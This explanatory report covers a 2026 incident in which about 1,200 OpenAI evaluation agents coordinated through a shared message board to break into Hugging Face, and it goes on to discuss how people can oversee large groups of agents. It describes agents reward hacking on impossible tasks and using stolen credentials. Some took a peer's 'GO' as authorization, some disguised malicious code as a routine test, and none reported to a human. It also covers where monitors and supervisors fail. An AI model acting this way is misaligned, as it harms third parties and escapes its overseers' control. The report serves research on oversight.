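### Why agents joined and which refused

The models write out their reasoning before they act, so there is a record of the reasons they gave. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

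| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

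Nearly all of these agents connected the attack with passing their test, and only a quarter mentioned orders or a division of labour. The investigators had no time to check the labels in the table carefully, and written reasoning may leave out some of what drives a model, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours of one agent showing that a way in worked. This could be conformity, as when models switch to a wrong majority's answer. But copies of one model with the same problem would also tend to react alike to the same news, even if the others' actions had no influence on them. One agent gave both kinds of reason: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

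Helping others was more prominent in the board's other projects. Some agents ran experiments for the group that would probably ruin their own attempts. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer told it that the result would save hundreds of others and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, then decided to go ahead, although the investigators could not confirm that it did.

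These sacrifices were smaller than they sound. KAM1196A, like many of the volunteers, had already seen the flag by an illegitimate route and expected the scorer to fail it for that. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it, but decided the risk to its own result was too high and dropped the plan minutes before submitting. But many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own task, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that only used the others' work without contributing.

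Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that read about the break-in and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Wijk and colleagues describe another that recognised malicious activity and stayed away, and a third that declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. There is no published count of refusals, but they must have been rare among agents on the board that day, since more than 90% joined.

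The objections that succeeded could be oddly narrow. One agent asked the board whether it could send a polite email to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent, 38148C, vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. 38148C appears to be the same agent that had found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone.

A peer could also persuade an agent to continue despite its doubts. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the work, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and continued. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents in some settings, which may explain why the agent treated a peer's message as authorization.

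No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it, but none of these agents tried. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, others wrote that they had no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

### What people saw before July 8

The board that PHASEONE10841 started was not the first. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists signs that go back two months:

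- On May 12, an agent in training left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
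- On July 4, heavy traffic from agents put Artifactory out of service. Responders found that someone had taken control of it, closed the security holes they knew of and rebuilt it, which also wiped the board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

People mostly saw one agent breaking a rule, or a server under attack or overloaded, and each had an ordinary explanation and remedy. The responders in July treated the outage as a breach and made repairs that suited one. But the agents' habit of looking for one another was in the models, so rebuilding the server could not remove it. A new board appeared the day after the evaluations resumed.

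According to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders of the July response. Responders had already found the board on June 27, so the difficulty of reading the group can't be the only explanation. Some people had seen the channel without realising what it meant, and those who decided to restart the evaluations apparently didn't know about it.

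People can know that agents have a channel for communicating without realising that the agents are acting as a group. One of the later investigators admits to this mistake in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Press reports had already said that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, but the investigator assumed that this was a garbled description of something minor, such as agents occasionally coming across one another's files.

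The messages themselves and the agents' written reasoning would have revealed much more. OpenAI had automated monitors for such reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A monitor running in July would probably have done less well, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

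Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm came on July 19, by which time agents had also gained control of part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20 and announced the link the next day.

### Six days with the record

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between July 30 and August 16. On the first visit they began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI then added about 200 more. Later checks showed that these contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. On the third visit OpenAI provided a much fuller set, which it chose by searching for every agent that had touched the main board. The final total was about 1,300 transcripts.

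To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI analyst look for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact posting action for 93 and a likely author for another six. This is good evidence that few participants were missing, although many transcripts had gaps.

The investigators could not read all this themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that took time to notice. One copy left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The copies also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, disguised as a routine test, without making clear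 that it was deceptive.

Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught no analyst lying, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed. Even an honest analyst may find nothing odd in reasoning that resembles its own. A model from another company would at least have been more likely to make different mistakes.

Some of their findings are therefore more reliable than others. The number of messages is reliable because it comes from a copy of the board itself. The times of events are estimates. When the investigators tested them against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the estimates could be hours off where a transcript contained few clues. The motives are the least certain because they depend on an unreliable analyst's reading of what a model wrote about itself.

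The limits on access are a more serious criticism. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The formal period began on June 26, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 7. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and what the agents did to OpenAI's systems after July 13. So outsiders can check OpenAI's account of how the group operated much better than its account of where the group came from or whether staff should have stopped it sooner.

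OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty passages. The investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment, apart from about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that they were conscious that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting. OpenAI extended a planned two-day visit to six days and supplied more data when the investigators asked for it. Without that data, the report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

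### Swarm, tribe or reward-seeking

*Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes a dispute between people who see the incident as the start of a machine civilisation and people who see it as an ordinary security failure involving badly isolated software. The security failures were real and explain how agents could reach one another and the internet, but not why 1,200 agents used that access to work together.

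People usually call the group a swarm. Some facts support the name. The agents started separately, nobody controlled them centrally, and they found each other through traces left in a shared place, much as ants follow a scent. They also called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that the label deserves attention because a model's idea of what it is can affect what it does, and people associate swarms with stupid or destructive behaviour as well as with collective intelligence. One agent wrote "We should obey collective", but nobody has tested whether agents would have behaved differently under another name.

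The word "swarm" can also suggest a shared purpose that the record doesn't support. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026) reported that the agents divided up tasks to carry out the hack and "hide their tracks from human researchers". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, and that their efforts to alter records were aimed at a scorer the agents imagined. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents were hiding from people, but warn that their search could have missed stronger ones.

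In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Michael Morris (2026) argues that "swarm" understates what happened and that the agents are a tribe. He says tribes differ from swarms in having shared norms, ideals that inspire sacrifice, and lasting institutions.

The best evidence for this is how customs spread. One agent set up a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages. Hours later another agent looked at such a mailbox, described it as a new convention and made its own. The agent that restored the missing file looked for a precedent first. Agents that found the board after July 13 adopted the signatures an earlier group had introduced. Reacting to neighbours doesn't explain these cases well, because the agents were following practices they had learned about from the group's past.

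The evidence for sacrifice is weaker, since most volunteers believed they had little to lose. Morris also writes that the steps emerged spontaneously, in the order they evolved in humans. But the agents probably adapted customs such as holds, vetoes and signatures far more than they invented them. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, and part of that training happened while earlier agents were running a message board. The model had also learned from human writing, in which these customs are common.

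Duarte (2026), in *AI Insurgencies?*, compares the group with a guerrilla movement. Carlos Duarte, who directs an institute of intercultural studies in Cali, used 98 messages quoted in the published reports. He finds leadership, recruitment and desertion, but no office that would outlast its holder. He also finds that the group had no cause of its own, because the grader had set its goal. The messages are a small selection that others chose for their interest, so they can't show how common any of this was. The lack of a cause is still a good reason not to call the group a "tribe", since a tribe's members usually want it to continue and these agents mostly wanted to pass a test.

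OpenAI begins its explanation with that test. It attributes the incident to reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend), along with persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. In its reviews, OpenAI found that some training runs had rewarded models for probing their surroundings and cheating, and that this behaviour became more common as one of those runs went on.

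The strongest evidence for this reading is which tasks the agents discussed. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If the models had just been looking for company, agents with solvable tasks should have taken part much more often. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

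Reward-seeking alone doesn't explain why agents helped peers when they gained nothing by it, or why one treated a stranger's "GO" as permission. OpenAI adds that agents took on one another's goals. This describes the cases fairly but explains less than the rest of its account. The company also has an interest in calling the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of circumstances, and outsiders have not been able to examine the training data behind its explanation.

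OpenAI's reading still best fits the evidence on why the agents acted, and communication explains how so many of them acted together. Morris is right that they quickly built up customs, but a group can have customs without any purpose beyond its members' scores. An experiment could test this by giving agents a shared board and tasks they can all solve. If the agents posted almost nothing, cheating on impossible tasks probably held the July group together. If they still recruited one another, kept up their rules and took risks for their peers, "tribe" would be a much better name for them.

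## What swarm studies imply for overseeing many AI agents

By June 27, people at OpenAI had found that agents were using a shared service as a message board, and they let the run continue. Swarm experiments help explain how someone can have a group in view and still misjudge it. They suggest this argument:

1. People judge a group largely by its visible results.
2. Visible results show little about how the members interact.
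3. In a many-instance deployment, the interaction can decide what happens.
4. So a supervisor's overall impression is not enough to decide whether to trust the group.

### Does the argument hold?

Swarm studies suggest that people judge a group by whatever is easy to see, not only by its results. A good record led people to rely on a swarm more, but Nam and colleagues found that how its members lined up and spread out mattered more to trust. Broken robots also put people off, even when the results were equal. With AI agents, what is easy to see is usually the finished work and the agents' own summary of how they did it.

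Groups can reach much the same result in different ways. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had pairs of copies of one language model play a foraging game that 764 people had also played. Each player chose one of nine places, and the farther places had more food but more danger from a predator. The pair then went to the midpoint of its two choices and shared the outcome. In both human and AI pairs, the cautious player's and the bold player's choices moved towards each other. But people adjusted to their partner's latest choice, while the agents showed no detectable response to it, a difference that someone who saw only where the pairs ended up would have missed.

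If a computer can check the result, though, how the group got there may not matter, as long as the check covers everything people care about. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents at Anthropic wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The proof is correct whether the agents cooperated or got in each other's way. In July, by contrast, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so it couldn't distinguish an agent that had exploited the intended flaw from one that had stolen the answer.

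People disagree more about whether interaction between AI agents affects what the group does. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents, and suggests that quirks that are harmless in single agents might add up to harm. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a group can lack a safety property that all its members have. For example, if every agent stops when told to but first hands its unfinished job to another agent, the work continues even though each agent obeyed.

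A commenter on the online essay *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* objects that no group dynamic caused the July attack, because each agent put its goal above obeying the law or avoiding damage. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes an agent as a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries out that step and adds the result to the prompt, which keeps growing. Splitting a job among several such programs may do little more than keep each prompt to a manageable length.

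The commenter may well be right about what the July agents wanted, but most of them hadn't found a way into Hugging Face by themselves. As *AI: the swarm is here* points out, the message board let agents use each other's discoveries, and most agents on the board soon joined the attack once one had shown that a way in worked. Isolated agents might have been just as willing to attack but mostly unable to. This shows that interaction *can* decide what happens. It is also a reason to keep improving individual agents, since a shared way in does little harm if no agent wants to use it.

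Supervisors have more need to understand how a group of agents works than airline passengers have to understand a plane. Passengers can rely on planes' long record, but a record is good evidence only for similar conditions, and groups of agents change quickly. A perfect record with ten agents, for example, would not have shown that 100 would overload a shared machine. When Zhang and colleagues ran 100 agents on one machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

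The argument therefore holds best for groups that are new or growing, or that could cause damage that no check covers. For a small group with a long record on work that can be checked, an overall impression may be enough.

### Where robots are a poor guide

People in Capelli and colleagues' virtual reality experiment could almost always tell which cube the robots were approaching, but AI agents that exchange messages have no motion or shape to watch. A designer could draw each agent as a dot and place those that exchange messages close together. The picture would depend on the designer's choices, though, and an orderly one could lead people to trust the agents more than they should.

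Agents leave text, including their written reasoning, which should make them easier to understand than drones, but they write much faster than people can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. Anthropic's 1,000 agents wrote roughly 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours. At that average reading speed, keeping up would have taken about 3,650 people reading without a break.

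Unlike a drone, an AI agent can also give a fluent written reason for almost anything it has done. A supervisor who finds the reason convincing may stop investigating.

Agents are harder to sample when they have different roles. If drones are interchangeable, any 30 give a fair picture of the rest. But if one agent among 1,000 assigns most of the work, a random sample of 30 has only a 3% chance of including it, so the supervisor has to look for that agent deliberately.

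The swarm findings that don't depend on motion are more likely to carry over to AI agents. People will probably reject fewer errors from agents that are usually right, and correct a group too soon if they don't know how long it takes to settle after a command. Nobody has tested either prediction with hundreds of AI agents, and some of the robot experiments had only about 30 participants.

### Checking the work of one agent

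There is little direct evidence on people overseeing AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that are among the more realistic. In each, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of a web-browsing agent.

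In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, list the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding runs that failed for technical reasons or ran out of time, the person and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the appetisers in five of ten and the aquarium in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

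The second study tested three kinds of summary of finished work. People recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. People's explanations for their judgments are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get the answer wrong by misreading one price.

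In the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the agent's full record and linked each one to the relevant evidence. People judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
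|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display, but they were more confident about the errors they missed. With only 12 participants, a real improvement could have gone undetected. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of judging a display by asking supervisors whether they feel well informed.

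### Running several agents at once

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 software developers who run several coding agents in parallel. Eight of the developers usually ran three agents at a time. The most anyone had run this way was eight agents, although one developer could also hand small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

They then built a tool with a planning page, a log of each agent's actions and a dashboard that marked which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers spent 20 minutes on six small programming jobs with the tool and 20 minutes on a similar set without it.

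| | Usual tools | With the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Jobs finished per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Agents people felt comfortable supervising in future | 2.6 | 4.0 |

People worked much faster, and tracking the agents took less effort. But they didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent. They also didn't have to review the code, so it's unclear whether working faster let more mistakes through.

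That omission matters because developers often miss problems in agents' code. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

A supervisor of three agents can give each one its job and read its questions. Going from three agents to 1,000 that answer one another is a far larger change than going from one to three, and these experiments can't show what happens to people's judgement as the group grows.

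### Asking agents who was responsible

A supervisor who can't read everything has reason to be cautious about relying on the agents' own accounts of what happened. In the foraging game, players divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner after each round. People and agents both claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the bias was smaller in agents.

Okada and colleagues compared these answers with how the players behaved. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests when choosing a place also tended to divide responsibility less selfishly. This link was weaker among the agents and disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. They conclude that oversight based on agents' own reports could be misleading.

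The difference between people and agents is modest. The correlation between how they divided credit and how much weight they gave their partner was −0.25 for people and −0.15 for agents, so even for people, the division of credit accounted for only about 6% of the variation in that weight. The agents were all copies of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, playing in pairs with instructions that set their attitude to risk. They answered on a five-point scale rather than in their own words, so the results are narrow evidence about AI agents in general. Still, a company that keeps its own logs doesn't need to depend on agents' reports.

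### Four proposals and what they would cost

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want companies to give supervisors better support. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve an agent's work lose the skill and attention they need to judge it. Among other things, they suggest that companies:

- have supervisors write down their own view before they see the agent's
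- plant known errors in the agent's work, and give supervisors a break or retraining if they miss them
- rotate people between tasks, some of them without AI
- separate the person who checks the work from anyone who benefits when it passes

Mitchell and colleagues base their suggestions on decades of research on automation and on newer studies of AI users, though they acknowledge that some of the suggestions are new. They argue that better displays would not be enough because no display cures fatigue. The results of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support them, since a better display did not increase the number of errors people caught. The suggestions would take staff time, slow the work and involve a good deal of surveillance, because measuring a supervisor's attention produces records that an employer could use for other purposes. Most of them also help one person with one decision, but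 supervisors of a large group of agents may never see the decision that matters.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) call for as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch, so fewer captains will turn back next time. Well-behaved agents could face the same pressure from badly behaved ones. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes what a platform could do, such as setting rules for how agents interact, making them disclose information and penalising manipulation.

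Most of the evidence for this comes from analogies with human institutions. The July incident partly supports it, because the agents' own rules often failed when nobody could enforce them. However, those agents all worked in one company's systems, and OpenAI could have limited where they could write without anyone else's cooperation. On the open internet, competing companies would have to agree on rules, and someone would have to identify each agent and punish violations. Limiting communication also leads agents to repeat one another's work.

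Davenport would ban large swarms. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), he argues that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, and that nobody could know what all the agents in a larger group are doing. He cites no study for the number, but it is plausible, since the developers in Long and colleagues' experiment felt comfortable with four agents, even with a tool designed to help.

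A ban doesn't depend on anyone judging a group correctly, but it would have stopped Anthropic's Fermat run and the roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A ban is also hard to define. OpenAI intended its July agents to work separately, so a law against deploying swarms might not have covered them, while a limit on the number of copies running at once would shut down every popular chatbot. The rule would have to be based on the number of agents that *can* affect one another, which companies don't always know.

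Anthropic's practice is closer to giving a large group of agents narrow, checkable work. Zhang and colleagues asked one lead agent and 999 helper agents to prove 60 statements, with a shared database and no internet access. No researcher directed them, and they finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier project, in which a researcher worked with dozens of agents, took 11 days and used about three times as many tokens.

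This run shows that a large group of agents can do difficult work without a person following each step. But it is only one run, its organisers call it a toy experiment, and the agents started with 47 lemmas from the earlier project. Few jobs have a checker as strict as Lean. The computing is also expensive. At the list price of $40 per million output tokens in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), 2 billion tokens would cost an outside customer about $80,000, not counting input tokens.

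It makes sense for a company running its own agents to start by limiting where they can write and giving them work that a machine can check, because neither measure depends on a tired person noticing a problem. Support for supervisors is most useful for the decisions still left to people. Davenport's number would work better as a threshold for requiring approval than as a ban. For example, if more than ten agents can write to the same place, a named person should have to approve the run and have the authority to stop it.

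### A display for a thousand agents

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 copies of a model spend a weekend converting a company's software from one programming language to another. They share a task list, a file store and a message board. One supervisor looks at a display for ten minutes every hour.

The top of the display shows four measures of the group. All of them come from the company's logs, not from the agents' reports.

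| Measure | Usual range | Saturday, 2 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Converted files that pass their tests, per hour | 380–430 | 455 |
| Share of assignments from the five busiest agents | 8–15% | 38% |
| Results that a second agent reran before using them | 55–65% | 22% |
| Agents writing to a place outside the approved list | 0–2 | 31 |

This hour has the best results of the weekend. But a few agents have begun to direct the rest, most agents now use one another's work without checking it, and 31 have started writing to a new location. These changes may have an innocent explanation, such as a good coordinator and a new test server, but they give the supervisor a reason to look that the number of converted files alone would not have given.

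The measure of how often agents check one another is based on an idea in Chen (2026), *Trust Between AI Agents*. Teams of four agents had to assemble a password to escape from a room, and checking a teammate's answer cost a coin. When a teammate was always right, four of the six models checked 60% to 85% less than they did with no memory of earlier games. After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed a much larger share of their checks to the teammate that had failed, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rechecked the whole team. This is similar to the difference between component-specific and system-wide trust in people.

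More checking isn't always better. The model that never learned to trust did worst in every scenario with failures, nearly always because its team couldn't reach a decision. So a fall in checking from 60% to 22% could mean that the agents have good reason to trust one another or that they are just following the group. Chen's experiment used only five or ten runs for each condition with a shared history, and it is better evidence that the rate of checking can be measured than that any particular rate is safe.

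Below the four measures are excerpts from individual agents. At 238 words a minute, the average reading speed that Long and colleagues use, ten minutes is enough for about 2,400 words, or 12 excerpts of 200 words. If these agents write as fast as Anthropic's did, the group produces some 52 million words an hour, so the supervisor reads about one word in 22,000. The choice of excerpts therefore matters a great deal:

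- Five come from the agents that give out the most work, since a random sample would probably miss them.
- Four come from agents that triggered a warning, in this case by writing outside the approved list.
- Three come from agents chosen at random, in case something is happening that none of the measures covers.

If a share *p* of the agents is doing something odd, the chance that at least one of *n* random excerpts comes from such an agent is *1 − (1 − p)^n*.

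| Agents doing it | After 1 hour (3 excerpts) | After 8 hours (24) | After 48 hours (144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 66% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 14% | 71% | over 99% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 3% | 21% | 76% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.3% | 2% | 13% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the excerpt shows the odd behaviour and that the supervisor recognises it. The people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study recognised only 13 of 24 wrong answers, even though checking was their only task. At that rate, the chance of catching, within eight hours, something that 50 agents are doing falls from 71% to about 48%.

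The supervisor also needs to know what to do about a warning. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that passing a problem to a person doesn't help if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it. The company could decide in advance that when two measures leave their usual range, the supervisor blocks writing to shared places for 15 minutes and reads more excerpts. That would lose the company up to 250 agent-hours of work. Acting on a single measure would be quicker but would cause more false alarms. If each of the four measures leaves its range by chance in one hour out of 100, there would be about two false alarms in a 48-hour weekend. Right after new instructions, the supervisor should give the group time to settle unless the warning suggests immediate harm.

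Even a well-run display would miss several problems. Copies tend to share errors, so if all 1,000 agents misread the same instruction, they would pass one another's checks and every measure would look normal. If the tests were incomplete, the count of converted files would include broken ones. A gradual change could become part of the "usual range". Agents could also do serious damage in the half hour between two looks at the display.

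The most worrying gap is a channel that nobody thought to log. In July, a display that counted only messages on approved channels would have shown little communication among the agents. Logging every place that more than one agent can write to, whatever its purpose, would help, but the company would need to know about all of them.

No one has tested a display like this. Researchers could record real runs and plant a change in half of them, such as a new leader or a false belief that spreads. Some supervisors would see the four measures and the excerpts, and others would see only the number of converted files. Researchers should measure how many planted changes each group catches, how quickly it catches them, how often it stops a healthy run, and how confident supervisors are when they miss a planted change.
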